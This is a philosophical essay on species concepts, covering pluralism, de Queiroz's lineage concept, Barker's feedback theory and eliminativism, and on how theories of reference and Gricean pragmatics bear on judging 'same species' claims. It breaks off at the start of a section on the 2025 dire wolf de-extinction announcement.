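Kyle Stanford (1995), in *For Pluralism and Against Realism About Species*, accepts pluralism but rejects realism about species. In his view, definitions of species divide organisms into groups for study, and the right division depends on what biologists want to explain at the time. Two populations could then stop being one species because biologists had taken up new questions, even if the animals had not changed.

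Ereshefsky (1998), in *Species Pluralism and Anti-Realism*, denies that the influence of biologists' interests is the problem, and he seems right. Doctors classify people by blood type to make transfusions safe, but their interest does not make blood types less real. Similarly, biologists may study gene exchange for their own reasons, but whether two populations exchange genes does not depend on those reasons.

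### Whether pluralists can reject any definition

In the 1980s Sober, Ghiselin and Hull objected that pluralism allows any definition of species. A pluralist who already accepts a dozen definitions seems to have no clear reason to reject one that sorts animals by weight.

Dupré and Ereshefsky answer that pluralists can judge a definition as scientists judge a theory, by asking whether its assumptions are testable, consistent with each other and compatible with the rest of biology. The biological concept, for example, assumes that interbreeding produces stable lineages and that nothing else does, and biologists can test both claims. Sorting organisms by weight involves no claim about what produces or maintains the groups, so biologists would have nothing to test.

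This answers the objection, but a testable assumption can still be false. Bacteria that seldom exchange genes still seem to form lasting clusters, which counts against the claim that only interbreeding produces them. A pluralist can keep the biological concept by weakening its assumption and treating interbreeding as one of several causes of stable lineages, though the resulting concept is more modest than the definition Mayr defended.

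These criteria also don't settle how many definitions there should be. Brigandt (2003), in *Species Pluralism Does Not Imply Species Eliminativism*, points out that biologists have at least four definitions based on interbreeding alone, and criticizes Ereshefsky for treating them as one without explaining why. If small differences between definitions matter, there could be far more than three kinds of species.

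In papers published in 2012 and 2013, some conservation biologists recommended the biological species concept over the phylogenetic one because the phylogenetic concept yields more species, and a limited conservation budget would have to be divided among them. A shortage of money is not evidence that two populations are one species, but if several definitions are correct, as pluralists believe, cost is a reasonable way to choose which to write into a law.

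### De Queiroz's single definition

Kevin de Queiroz thinks that the rival definitions already agree about what a species is. In his general lineage concept, species are "separately evolving metapopulation lineages", where a metapopulation is a group of connected populations. Being such a lineage is the only property a species must have. After it separates, a lineage may acquire reproductive barriers, a distinct niche, a fixed difference in colour or a single ancestor of its own. De Queiroz regards these as evidence that the separation has happened.

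After a flood cuts the three hills off from one another, the lizards on each hill have their own colour, but they might still breed successfully if someone brought them together. A biologist looking for barriers to breeding would find one species, and one looking for fixed differences would find three. De Queiroz can reply that both biologists are looking for signs of separation, and that some signs appear sooner than others.

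*On the failure of modern species concepts* makes a similar diagnosis. It traces the confusion to 1942, when Mayr called several ways of identifying species "concepts". On this view, much of the later argument between monists and pluralists was unnecessary, because both sides were treating methods of identification as definitions.

Some biologists have probably confused what a species is with how to test for one, but not all have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a biologist who denies that asexual organisms form species is not recommending a test. No evidence about whether two asexual lineages are separate would change this biologist's mind, because the disagreement is about what a species is.

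A more serious difficulty is that biologists need some way to tell one lineage from two. Before the flood, nearly all genes passed between the hills, but selection kept the lizards on each hill a distinct colour. The lizards were one lineage if evolving separately means not exchanging genes, but three if it means responding separately to selection. The older definitions already differed on this question, so using the word "lineage" seems to hide their disagreement without resolving it.

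Barker presents this as a dilemma. If de Queiroz does not say what separate evolution is, his definition is too vague for anyone to judge its accuracy. If he means only that a group of populations has its own line of descent, far too many groups qualify. Subspecies often have their own lines of descent, and so do some groups that contain several species. De Queiroz accepts this result and writes of "species within species". Barker wants a reason to believe it, since most biologists think that species matter more to their theories than smaller or larger groups do, but he does not claim that it is false.

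The zoologist Frank Zachos has replied that the missing details concern how to detect species, and that the definition is exact enough for biologists, if not for philosophers. Barker answers that chemists could tell many elements apart long before they learned, early in the twentieth century, that all atoms of an element have the same number of protons. If they had decided in 1890 that their idea of an element was clear enough, they would have given up the search just before it succeeded. This comparison shows why biologists should keep looking for a more exact definition, but it doesn't show that one exists.

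### Whether biologists have adopted it

Many taxonomists write as if de Queiroz's definition were settled. In *Consensus and a Unified Species Paradigm*, Conix (2022) checked whether their colleagues agree. He treated de Queiroz's definition as equivalent to earlier ones that also describe species as independently evolving lineages.

He first read successive editions of seven widely used textbooks. The general biology books gave most attention to the biological species concept, and none reported a consensus on lineages. Two of the three evolutionary biology books reported such a consensus, but the next edition of one omitted the passage.

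In research papers, by contrast, citations of the main works on the lineage definition rose between 1998 and 2019 as a share of the relevant literature, while citations of works on rival definitions fell after the early 2000s. Conix also read 217 papers that cited de Queiroz and 298 that cited the originators of rival definitions. Just over half of the papers citing de Queiroz used or supported his definition, compared with less than 10 per cent for the rivals. Of the papers citing de Queiroz, 14 per cent described biologists as reaching a consensus on his definition or described it as a major shift in taxonomy.

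Conix concludes that taxonomists are largely converging on the lineage definition. The gap between just over half and less than 10 per cent probably exaggerates this convergence. Biologists who rely on interbreeding have little need to cite Mayr's 1942 book, because everyone knows the definition, so those who do cite it may be mostly historians and critics of the idea. Conix also warns that his sample consists mainly of highly cited papers and shows what taxonomists write, not how they work. In the survey by Pušić and colleagues, only 14 of 193 biologists preferred the lineage definition, though Conix notes that none of them identified as a taxonomist.

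Even taxonomists who accept the lineage definition disagree about how to apply it. José Padial and Ignacio De la Riva think that every separate lineage is a species, so a taxonomist only has to find the lineages. Zachos and his co-authors think that finding lineages is objective but deciding which to rank as species is subjective. The two sides could agree on every giraffe lineage and still disagree about the number of giraffe species. The lineage definition has won many supporters, but they still disagree about the cases that divided them before.

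### Barker's feedback theory

Barker doubts that the pluralists' kinds of species are distinct. Populations that exchange genes often also face the same selection, and pluralists have not shown that calling such a group an "interbreeding species" or an "ecological species" changes what biologists can explain or predict. He reports that in most clear cases of bacterial species, gene exchange and selection work together.

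He proposes that a species is a group of populations in which such causes strengthen one another. Suppose populations of a plant exchange genes and so come to have flowers of similar colours. Because they are alike, selection affects them in similar ways. If it favours a colour that attracts pollinators, they visit more often and carry more pollen between the populations, which exchange more genes as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such a case from South America. Definitions based on interbreeding and on selection each describe one part of this loop.

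Biologists could test Barker's theory by measuring how strongly gene flow, shared traits and shared selection reinforce one another in many groups of populations, then plotting each group on a graph with one axis for each cause. If Barker is right, species should cluster where the feedback is strong, while genera and families should lie mostly near zero. Nobody has yet tested this directly, and he offers the theory as an example of what biologists might now look for.

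Such a cluster would be good evidence that species differ from genera in more than name. It would also weaken the case for pluralism, because most species would have something important in common. But the poplars and cottonwoods, which have plenty of gene flow and little shared selection, would lie outside it, and so would the butterflies. Barker allows that the cluster may have fuzzy edges. His theory could therefore explain why the word "species" is useful and still leave many disputed pairs undecided.

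### What is left of the general word

If pluralists find no feature common to all species, they have to decide what to do with the word "species". Kitcher and Dupré favour a disjunctive definition, on which a species is an interbreeding lineage, or an ecological one, or a phylogenetic one, and so on. Ereshefsky thinks the lack of a unifying feature is a reason to doubt that the species category exists.

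He considers several features that might unite all species and set them apart from larger groups. All species are lineages, but so are genera. Members of a species usually look alike, but members of a genus often do too. Interbreeding unites the members of many species but not of asexual ones, which are connected only through their ancestors. A definition that joined such features with "or" would cover every case, but he denies that it would describe a real category. Someone could invent a word for things that are either planets or potatoes, but the two would have nothing important in common. Brigandt reports that Ereshefsky proposes replacing "species" with three terms: "biospecies" for interbreeding groups, "ecospecies" for ecological ones and "phylospecies" for those that share an ancestry.

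Barker objects that Ereshefsky describes all three kinds of lineage as "basal", meaning roughly that they are the smallest lineages biologists classify. If that is a real similarity, species have something in common after all. Ereshefsky could reply that "basal" refers only to where taxonomists stop dividing, not to anything the lineages share. But then he would need another reason to think the three kinds belong in the same discussion.

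Barker also compares species to cystic fibrosis. More than 1,500 mutations can cause the disease, and doctors may treat patients differently depending on which one they have, but nobody concludes that the disease doesn't exist. The comparison shows that members of a real category need not have identical causes, but its help is limited because all those mutations damage the same gene. To show that species form such a category, Barker would need evidence that their various causes produce a common effect, as his feedback theory predicts.

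Brent Mishler, who helped to develop the monophyly version of the phylogenetic concept, thinks that species are "not special". He argues that attempts to find a test that separates species from every other rank have always failed and are unlikely to succeed. Barker replies that most of the failed attempts looked for one property that every species must have, and that biologists have learned from them to look for interacting causes. This makes success more likely than Mishler supposes, but only slightly until someone tests a theory based on such causes.

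The philosopher John Wilkins compares species to mountains. Geologists explain mountains by the movement of tectonic plates but don't use the category of mountains to explain anything else. Similarly, Wilkins thinks, biologists explain species by processes such as gene exchange and adaptation, and the category of species explains nothing further. He accepts that species, like mountains, are real but have fuzzy edges. Barker objects that reproductive isolation is a property of whole groups of populations and explains why those groups stay distinct, so species-level facts do explain something. But a biologist can cite the isolation of a group without calling the group a species, which is close to what Wilkins claims.

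In 2018 Mishler and Wilkins proposed that taxonomists drop the rank of species, along with genus, family and all the others, and just name the branches of the evolutionary tree. The smallest named branches would be those that taxonomists did not yet have the evidence to divide, and later work might divide them further.

Brigandt accepts pluralism but wants to keep the general word "species". He calls species an "investigative kind", meaning a group of things that people first pick out by some pattern and then study to find what produces it. Doctors often name a syndrome this way, before they know its cause. People noticed that animals and plants come in distinct groups long before anyone could explain why, and Brigandt regards the various definitions as attempts to explain that pattern. That is why "ecospecies" and "biospecies" are both kinds of species rather than unrelated ideas with similar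 names.

Brigandt thinks that biologists should abandon a word like "species" under two related conditions. One is that the word can no longer serve its purpose in general theories, because each branch of biology needs its own replacement. The other is that the reason for having the word turns out to be mistaken and the replacements have unrelated purposes. He denies that "species" meets either condition. Ecologists must consider ancestry and interbreeding, since both affect how populations behave, and several definitions combine interbreeding with ecology. Biologists can also use the general word without choosing a definition, as Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra did in their mathematical models of how predator and prey species affect each other's numbers.

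That is a good defence of the word for questions whose answers don't depend on exactly where one species ends. A model of foxes and rabbits works the same way under any definition, because every definition separates foxes from rabbits. The defence is much weaker for questions about boundaries and numbers, such as how many species of bird there are or whether bacterial species are worldwide. Nobody can answer these without choosing a definition, so Brigandt's first condition for abandoning the word seems to hold for them.

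Aaron Novick and Ford Doolittle (2021) also keep the general word "species" while accepting that different processes produce species. They describe the concept as a patchwork, in which biologists extend a definition from one group of organisms to another and alter it to fit, as microbiologists did with Mayr's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their view that most clusters of microbes result from both gene exchange and selection, so a microbiologist usually needs definitions based on both processes to explain a cluster. The patchwork account describes how biologists use the word better than a bare list of definitions would, but it gives them no way to choose between two definitions that group the same organisms differently.

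### What each view implies for "these are the same species"

Supporters of nearly all these views can agree with someone who says that two robins on a lawn are the same species. Even an eliminativist can say that the robins are the same biospecies, ecospecies and phylospecies. Supporters of the different views disagree about a grey lizard and a brown lizard from neighbouring hills, at the time when lizards still wandered between the hills and bred there.

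| View | "The grey lizard and the brown lizard are the same species" |
|---|---|
| Monism, with the biological concept | True, and anyone who denies it is mistaken |
| Monism, with the definition still to be found | Perhaps true and perhaps false; nobody knows yet |
| General lineage concept | True of the lineage that covers all the hills; also false of smaller lineages, if each hill has one |
| Kitcher's and Dupré's pluralism | True if it is about gene exchange, false if it is about fixed differences |
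| Stanford's pluralism | True or false depending on what biologists now want to explain |
| Ereshefsky's eliminativism | Not exact enough to assess; "the same biospecies" is true |
| Mishler and Wilkins's proposal | Better replaced by a statement about which named branches contain both |
| Brigandt's investigative kind, and the patchwork | Meaningful, but without a verdict until someone chooses a definition that suits the purpose |

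An "or" definition of species causes a further problem for pluralists, because "the same species" could then mean that two organisms share at least one group that counts as a species. On that reading, being the same species would not be transitive. A swamp white oak in Quebec and a bur oak beside it would be the same species because they exchange genes, and that bur oak and one in Texas would be the same species because they share a niche. But the swamp white oak and the Texas bur oak neither exchange genes nor share a niche, so they would be different species. Pluralists can avoid this by specifying which kind of species they mean and using it for all three trees.

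## What an old word refers to after its concept has split

A botanist today can say "biospecies" or "ecospecies" to make clear which kind of group she means, but nobody in 1800 could. Suppose someone in 1800 said "These are the same species" of two spaniels, then of a dog and a cat, and finally of a grey lizard and a brown one from neighbouring hills, when lizards still moved between the hills and bred there. Nearly everyone, then or now, would say the speaker was right about the spaniels and wrong about the dog and the cat. The lizards are harder, because nearly all their genes pass between the hills but their colours do not.

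Whether the speaker was right depends on what "species" referred to in 1800. One way to find out is to collect what people believed about species and look for whatever fits those beliefs. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, sets out this method, which he traces to Frank Ramsey, Rudolf Carnap and David Lewis. It treats a theoretical word as a description in disguise:

F = the x such that T(x)

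Here T(x) is the list of defining beliefs, with x in place of the word. For example, "atom" might mean whatever is the smallest part of matter that chemists can separate, differs from element to element, and combines in simple whole-number ratios. Scientists had to discover that anything fits that description.

The list for "species" in 1800 might include the claims that members look alike, breed true, are fertile only with one another, share an inner nature and descend from separately created stock. Nothing fits the whole list, because no stock was separately created. The word would then refer to nothing. Papineau counts simple sentences containing such a word as false, so even what the speaker said about the spaniels would have been false.

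Another belief from the same period, that God created each species separately, gives the opposite result. It implies that a species includes all the relatives of its members. Reviewing the philosopher Joseph LaPorte's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, John Dupré notes that biologists could have kept this condition after Darwin and concluded that there is only one species. The speaker would then have been right about the dog and the cat, but biologists sensibly dropped the condition.

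Papineau accepts that nothing settles exactly which beliefs define a word. He argues that this usually does no harm, because any reasonable selection picks out the same thing. That seems true of the spaniels, which are the same species whether the definition stresses looks, breeding true or fertility, but it isn't true of the lizards. Papineau would tighten the definition in such cases, which only helps people who use the word afterwards.

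The causal theory of reference, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, gives beliefs a much smaller role. On this theory, someone attaches a word to samples of a kind, and later speakers use it for that kind whatever they believe about it. The theory works well for the names of particular species. LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, gives the example of *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which Henry Fairfield Osborn named in 1905 as the species of a certain fossil. The specimen also belonged to broader groups, such as dinosaurs and animals, but the word "species" made clear which group Osborn was naming.

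That solution doesn't work for the word "species" itself. Pointing to dogs, robins and oaks and calling any group like those a species leaves open whether "like those" means that the members exchange genes, share a fixed difference from outsiders or share a niche.

### Kuhn's rule against overlapping kinds

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn argued that successive scientific theories can be "incommensurable", meaning they have no common measure. Many readers thought this implied that nobody could rationally choose between them. Kuhn later narrowed the claim. In the last fifteen years of his career, according to McDonough (2003), he came to see the problem as one of translating words for kinds.

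In *The Road Since Structure*, Kuhn (1990) thought that such words obey what he calls the no-overlap principle, which says that two kinds may share members only if one contains the other. The same vocabulary can include "dog" and "mammal" because all dogs are mammals, and "dog" and "cat" because no dog is a cat. If people met an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word for it. Kuhn's more realistic example is the duck-billed platypus, which lays eggs and suckles its young.

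Combining the old and new meanings of "planet" breaks the rule. Before Copernicus, astronomers counted the sun and the moon as planets but not the earth, and afterwards they did the reverse. Mars belongs to both groups, and neither group contains the other, so Kuhn thinks an astronomer cannot simply add the old kind to the modern vocabulary. He concludes that nobody can state in Ptolemy's vocabulary what Copernicus meant by "planets travel around the sun".

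People can still learn both vocabularies, as historians do. Kuhn says this makes them bilingual but not translators, and that they must always remember which vocabulary they are using. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he adds that a historian who borrows old terms has to keep them separate from the modern ones and reserve them for a special purpose. He lists "species" among the words that have changed as "planet" did.

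Kuhn holds that whether a sentence can be true or false at all depends on the vocabulary. When two vocabularies divide things in the same way, the same evidence counts in both, so a modern biologist can agree with the speaker about the spaniels. When they divide things differently, as with the lizards, a biologist who repeats the old words makes a new statement. She can explain what the speaker meant but cannot call it true or false in her own terms. Kuhn likewise denies that ancient writers were always simply mistaken when they used "gold" for samples that a chemist would now reject. Some of them thought that gold ripened slowly in the earth from lead, so on their view no sharp line separated it from other metals.

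Modern species concepts violate the no-overlap principle. Van Valen's bur oaks in Quebec belong with the nearby swamp white oaks by gene exchange, and with the bur oaks of Texas by niche. These two groups overlap, but neither contains the other. Yet Van Valen compared them in a single argument that any botanist can follow. Barker's feedback theory depends on such comparisons, because it concerns how gene exchange and shared selection affect each other. The everyday words "dog" and "pet" also violate the principle, since some dogs are pets, others are strays, and many pets are not dogs.

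Kuhn, who thought that each scientific specialty has its own vocabulary, could reply that biologists who use several species concepts are bilingual, and that the prefixes in "biospecies" and "ecospecies" show which vocabulary they are using. This is partly right, since the word "species" without a prefix does cause confusion, as it did in the debate over whether bacterial species are worldwide. But biologists can use both prefixed words in the same sentence, so the words are not segregated in the way Kuhn described. His principle seems true of filing systems, where a curator has to put each specimen in one drawer, but not of whole languages.

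If one language can contain overlapping terms, a modern biologist can say what the old speaker was talking about, though perhaps not in one word. Kuhn's discussion of water supports this. Chemists in 1750 regarded water as essentially liquid, whereas H₂O includes ice and steam, so the two terms don't cover the same things. But Kuhn grants that a modern chemist can pick out what people called water in 1750 by describing it as liquid H₂O.

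McDowell (2025) interprets the later Kuhn as holding that a historian understands an old vocabulary by recognising the problems people developed it to solve. A farmer in 1800 may have wanted to know which animals would breed together, and a collector which skins to store together. Knowing these aims would help a historian understand both. But if the farmer called the lizards one species and the collector called them two, the historian would still have to decide whether either was mistaken.

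### Referring partly to several things

The philosopher Hartry Field proposed a way to assess such statements in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). His example was the word "mass" as physicists used it before Einstein. Relativity theory has two quantities that resemble the older one. Proper mass is the same at any speed, while relativistic mass grows with speed and is 1.25 times the proper mass at 60 per cent of the speed of light. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field thought that no fact settles which of the two quantities Newtonians referred to, and that their word "mass" partially referred to both.

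Field assesses an old sentence by giving the word one of its exact meanings throughout, checking whether the sentence is true, and repeating this for each of the other meanings. Philosophers call each admissible way of making an unclear word exact a precisification. The sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "A body's mass does not depend on its speed" is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass, so it was neither true nor false when a Newtonian said it.

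The same method works for "These are the same species". The table uses three modern definitions as precisifications.

| Pair | Biological | Diagnosability | Ecological | The old sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two spaniels | Same | Same | Same | True |
| A dog and a cat | Different | Different | Different | False |
| A grey and a brown lizard | Same | Different | Unclear | Neither |

On this account the speaker was right about the spaniels, wrong about the dog and the cat, and neither right nor wrong about the lizards. The sentence about the lizards would have been neither true nor false even if the speaker had known every fact about their genes, colours and habits.

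The results depend on which precisifications count as admissible. Breeds of dog differ in fixed, inherited ways, so a strict use of Cracraft's definition might put greyhounds and pugs in different species. Buffon's statement that two very unlike dogs are one species would then have been neither true nor false. It seems better to treat a definition that splits dogs as inadmissible, since Buffon used dogs as a standard example of one species. But this reasoning assumes that Buffon was right about dogs, so Field's method cannot then serve as independent evidence that he was.

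Adding precisifications can never increase the number of sentences that are true or false. If an added one counts any gene flow as enough to unite two populations, horses and donkeys are one species on that precisification, and Buffon's statement that they are two is no longer true. Someone who admitted all of the more than twenty definitions of "species" would find few old statements about closely related animals either true or false.

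### Organisms that never mate

Suppose a bacterium has just divided, and its lineage never takes in genes from others. The two new cells share an ancestor, a niche and every visible trait, so they are the same species under the diagnosability and ecological definitions. The biological concept doesn't settle whether they are, because Mayr did not apply it to organisms that never mate. The sentence "These are the same species" is therefore true on some precisifications but neither true nor false on the biological one, and Field's rule doesn't cover that case.

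This affects old statements as well as modern ones. Many dandelions set seed without fertilisation, and a botanist in 1800 would have been sure that two of them grown from the same plant were the same species.

One response is to count the missing verdict as "false", following the biologists who think that asexual organisms do not form species. The old statement about the dandelions would then be neither true nor false, which is hard to believe. The alternative is to ignore any definition that gives no verdict on the pair. This makes the botanist right, but the truth of different sentences then depends on different sets of definitions. Two sentences could each be true even if no single definition made both true, and joining them with "and" would then produce a sentence with no verdict. That cannot happen if at least one of the definitions covers every organism, as supporters of the diagnosability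 version intend theirs to do. Ignoring the missing verdicts therefore seems better, though it changes Field's rule.

Oddly, even for animals that mate, an "or" sentence about species can be true when there is no answer to which half is true. One example is "The grey lizard and the brown lizard are the same species, or they are not." The first half is true on the biological concept and the second half on the diagnosability version. Every precisification that settles the question makes one half true, so the whole sentence is true, but neither half is true on all of them.

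The word "mass" gives the opposite result. Newtonians believed both that a body's mass does not depend on its speed and that its momentum is its mass times its velocity. The first claim is true only of proper mass, and the second only of relativistic mass. Each claim is therefore neither true nor false, but their conjunction is false because it is false whichever of the two "mass" refers to.

Field's method keeps "the same species" transitive, which an "or" definition of species did not do for Van Valen's oaks. The method requires using one precisification throughout an argument, and on each precisification, if the first tree is the same species as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is the same species as the third. This advantage seems to outweigh the odd result about "or", which stops looking strange once we take the sentence to mean only that every way of fixing the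 word gives one answer or the other.

### Kitcher on separate uses of a word

Field assigns the same set of partial referents to every use of a word. Kitcher, whose pluralism about species came a little later, thought that different uses of one word can refer to different things. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) develops his 1978 idea that a word has a reference potential, which is the collection of ways in which a community fixes what uses of the word refer to. Each use goes back to an event in which somebody either was in contact with a thing or meant whatever fitted a certain description. To find the right event, a historian looks for the best explanation of why the speaker said what they did.

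Kitcher describes three aims that guide scientists, often without their noticing: to refer to what others refer to, to refer to a natural kind, and to refer to something they can specify. These aims can conflict, and a speaker may give priority to different ones at different times.

Kitcher's main example is the gene. Some early geneticists doubted that genes had anything to do with chromosomes, but he argues that they were still referring to pieces of chromosome, because those pieces caused the effects they studied. However, different uses of "gene" divided the chromosome in different places. Similarly, people who used the word "species" in 1800 may have been referring to populations linked by descent, even if they believed in separate creation, while differing over where to divide those populations.

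Suppose a breeder who followed Buffon had seen the grey and brown lizards produce healthy, fertile young, and called them "the same species," meaning that they could do so. The breeder's statement would be true. If a collector who followed Ray used the same words to mean that no lasting inherited difference separated the lizards, the collector's statement would be false. If a visitor had no test in mind and just meant to talk as others did, the visitor's words would refer to whatever theirs did. But if others used the words in both ways, that intention wouldn't determine which meaning applied, and the visitor's statement seems to be neither true nor false, as Field would say.

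It is hard to tell what a speaker's main intention was. Kitcher imagines two scientists who each offer a description and hope that it picks out a natural kind. If it turns out not to, one would give up the description and the other would keep it. The breeder, for instance, may have believed that all mules are sterile and that the horse and the donkey are therefore two species. On learning that mules occasionally have foals, the breeder might have merged the two species or abandoned the test. If the breeder never considered the question, there may be no fact about which the breeder would have done, and so no intention for a historian to recover.

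Kitcher also uses reference potential to answer Kuhn. He accepts that incommensurability exists if it means only that an old word and its modern successor have different reference potentials, and he regards it as harmless because modern scientists can still specify what each old use referred to. But he lists "species" with "acid" as a word for something that scientists could at first only point to and later learned to describe. That fits poorly with the pluralism he defended two years later, which holds that biologists have found several descriptions that pick out different groups.

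Brigandt asks similar questions about "homology", biologists' word for the relation between, for example, a human arm and a bat's wing. According to *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change*, biologists now have two concepts of homology that refer to different things. Brigandt suggests that what fixes a word's reference can vary with context, and perhaps also with the interests of the person studying it. A historian of farming and a historian of museums might then give different answers about the same remark on lizards. Their interests can reasonably affect which part of the speaker's meaning they report, but it would be much stranger if those interests could make the speaker right or wrong.

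### Whether biologists discovered the new meaning

LaPorte argues that "Whales are mammals, not fish" was vague in the older language, and that scientists later made it true by refining the words. He describes such conclusions as "stipulated to be true". The samples that people used to introduce a word often belong to several kinds, and the original use doesn't determine which of them the word refers to. LaPorte accepts a version of the causal theory, but many other philosophers who accept it think biologists discovered that people were wrong to call whales fish.

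Scientists discovered that whales descend from land mammals, but on LaPorte's account they decided that "fish" should exclude them. Such decisions can go differently in similar cases. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews contrasts whales with jade, which turned out to be two different minerals. Experts persuaded the public to stop calling whales fish, but people went on using "jade" for both minerals.

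LaPorte's view implies that the old speaker's statement about the lizards was unclear. A biologist who now calls them two species is not correcting a mistake, although she may have discovered that their colours are inherited and fixed. The change of meaning does not threaten scientific progress either. According to Metapsychology's *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, LaPorte argues that scientists change the meaning of a word like "species" because they have discovered that it is vague. They then understand both the old use and the new one better than earlier speakers could.

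"Species" is an awkward example for part of this account, because biologists have refined the word in several directions at once. In his review, Dupré doubts LaPorte's idea that scientists constantly tend to remove vagueness from their concepts, and the number of species concepts has grown since 1942, which supports Dupré. He also quotes LaPorte as seeing little prospect that scientists will discover which species concept to adopt. That might be too pessimistic. If biologists found the cluster that Barker's theory predicts, dogs, robins and oaks might turn out to have belonged to one natural category all along. The old word could then have referred to that category, and a speaker in 1800 could have been plainly wrong about a pair whose status now seems unclear.

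Biologists may still be able to agree or disagree with someone from 1800 about species, even if they have changed the meaning of the word. Richard (2020), in *Is Reference Essential to Meaning?*, argues that a word's meaning can change and still be the same meaning, just as a species of finch can evolve a new beak and remain the same species. He identifies a word's meaning with the assumptions that speakers share and use to understand one another. For example, people in 1919 assumed that only a man and a woman could marry, and many no longer do. Yet it still seems right to say that Canadians in 1919 and in 2019 both thought that married people mostly sleep in the same room.

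Richard then imagines a history that matches the real one until the end of 1929, after which societies become so conservative that nobody ever thinks of same-sex marriage. He argues in three steps:

1. "Marry" meant the same in both histories in 1919, because nothing had yet happened differently.
2. In the imagined history, people's use of the word hardly changes, so it still has that meaning in 2019.
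3. In the real history, the use changes somewhat, but not enough to give the word a different meaning.

So "marry" means the same in both histories in 2019, although it covers same-sex couples in only one. Richard concludes that a word can keep its meaning while its reference changes. The third step is the weakest because it relies on how people report one another's beliefs, and such reports can be loose. Giving up separate creation and hidden natures may also have changed "species" more than "marry" has changed. Still, it sounds natural to say that Buffon believed all dogs are one species and that most people today agree with him.

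We can imagine a similar pair of histories for "species". In one, every biologist after 1800 comes to define species by interbreeding, and in the other, by fixed differences. Biologists in the first history would say the speaker had been right about the lizards, and those in the second would say the speaker had been wrong. But the speaker said the same words in the same circumstances in both. Richard assumes that what a word means at a given time depends only on what has happened by then. If the same is true of what it refers to, the speaker cannot have been right in one history and wrong in the other. So unless something before 1800 already favoured one definition, the statement about the lizards was neither true nor false in either history.

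## How to answer a person who asks "same species?"

When someone asks "same species?" today, we can ask what they want to know, which we can't do with the speaker who talked about the lizards in 1800. People asking today also need an answer they can use. "Neither true nor false" may be the right verdict on an old sentence, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide which animals to put in the same cage.

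In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners normally assume a speaker is trying to cooperate. They expect the speaker to tell the truth, give as much information as they need and no more, stay relevant, and be clear and brief. They therefore infer more from a reply than its words state. In Grice's example, a driver has run out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him that there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be useless. If the passer-by knew that the garage was shut, his reply would be true but misleading.

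By these standards, a good reply about species is true, relevant, brief and not misleading. One way to find out what is relevant is to ban the disputed word and check what people still disagree about, as David Chalmers suggests in "Verbal Disputes" (2011). If Coyne and Stringer could not say "species", they could still agree that Neanderthals had children with modern humans and had very different skulls, and would have little left to argue about. The same ban works on questions. Someone who cannot ask whether two animals are "the same species" has to ask something more specific, such as whether they will have healthy young together or whether one permit covers both.

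### Six ways to reply

Suppose two giraffes belong to different species on the IUCN's list but would probably have fertile young together. A zoo keeper wants to know whether to breed the pair. A customs officer, whose official list still counts all giraffes as one species, wants to know whether a permit for one covers the other. Both ask a biologist, "Are these the same species?" A child who has just been to a museum asks the same question about Neanderthals and us.

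| Way of replying | To the keeper | To the officer | To the child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one definition silently (here, one that splits finely) | "No." | "No." | "No." |
| Use the asker's own concept | "Probably." | "Yes." | "Yes, they were human inside." |
| Answer only where all definitions agree | No verdict | No verdict | No verdict |
| List every verdict | A table | A table | A table |
| Answer the purpose behind the question | "They would probably have fertile calves, but the IUCN would count those as hybrids." | "Yes, your list has only one species of giraffe." | "Our ancestors had children with them, but they looked so different that some scientists call them another species." |
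| Ask what is meant | "Do you want to breed them?" | "Which list are you using?" | "Do you want to know if they were people like us?" |

The biologist can give the shortest answer by picking a definition without saying so, and for two robins that is enough. For the giraffes, answering "no" could lead the keeper to give up a cross that would produce healthy calves, and the officer to stop a shipment that her list allows. Neither would discover the mistake, because neither knows that the biologist chose a definition.

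A biologist who adopts the asker's own concept gives the officer the answer she needs, because the officer's list fixes what she means by "species." The keeper probably means something like Mayr's concept, so "probably" is also a fair reply. The child's question is harder because children, like many adults, seem to assume that each species has a hidden essence. A biologist who tells the child that Neanderthals were human inside endorses an idea that biology has given up.

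A biologist who answers only when all definitions agree is using Field's test for old sentences as a rule for what to say. This rule never produces a false answer, and it is enough for most pairs of familiar animals. But it would give none of the three askers here an answer, and two of them still have to act. A keeper who gets no answer will probably keep the giraffes apart, just as if the biologist had said "no". The officer's question does have an answer, because only one list counts.

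Listing every verdict can give the asker too much to follow, though it appeals to a biologist who is afraid of being wrong. For Neanderthals, even four definitions produced a table with conditions attached to two of the verdicts, and a child would stop listening before the end. Such a list can also mislead by suggesting that every verdict matters equally to the asker. A keeper planning a cross, for example, has little use for a verdict based on coat patterns.

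When the biologist answers according to each person's purpose, the officer hears a plain "yes" and the keeper hears a warning about the same two animals, and both replies are true. But the biologist may guess the purpose wrongly. The keeper may only want to write a sign for the enclosure, in which case a forecast about calves is no use. Asking first prevents this mistake, though it takes longer. The biologist can ask what the person wants to do with the answer, since nearly everyone can say that and few could explain what they mean by "species". This is worth asking when a mistake would be hard to undo, as with a breeding pair. An officer holding a permit and a list has already made her purpose clear, so the biologist needn't ask her.

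The biologist can just say "yes" or "no" when the definitions agree. When they disagree, it seems best to use the definition that fits the asker's purpose, and to ask about that purpose if it isn't clear. If another definition would change the answer, the biologist should also name the one in use, in a few words such as "on your list" or "if you mean whether they can breed", so that the asker can object. Naming the definition also guards against answerers choosing one that suits them instead of the asker, which critics accuse a biotechnology company in Texas of doing with the dire wolf.

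### The dire wolf announcement

Dire wolves were large predators that lived in the Americas until roughly 10,000 to 13,000 years ago. On 7 April 2025, Colossal Biosciences announced the "rebirth" of the species in *Colossal Announces World's First De-Extinction*. The company had three pups, two males called Romulus and Remus and a third called Khaleesi.

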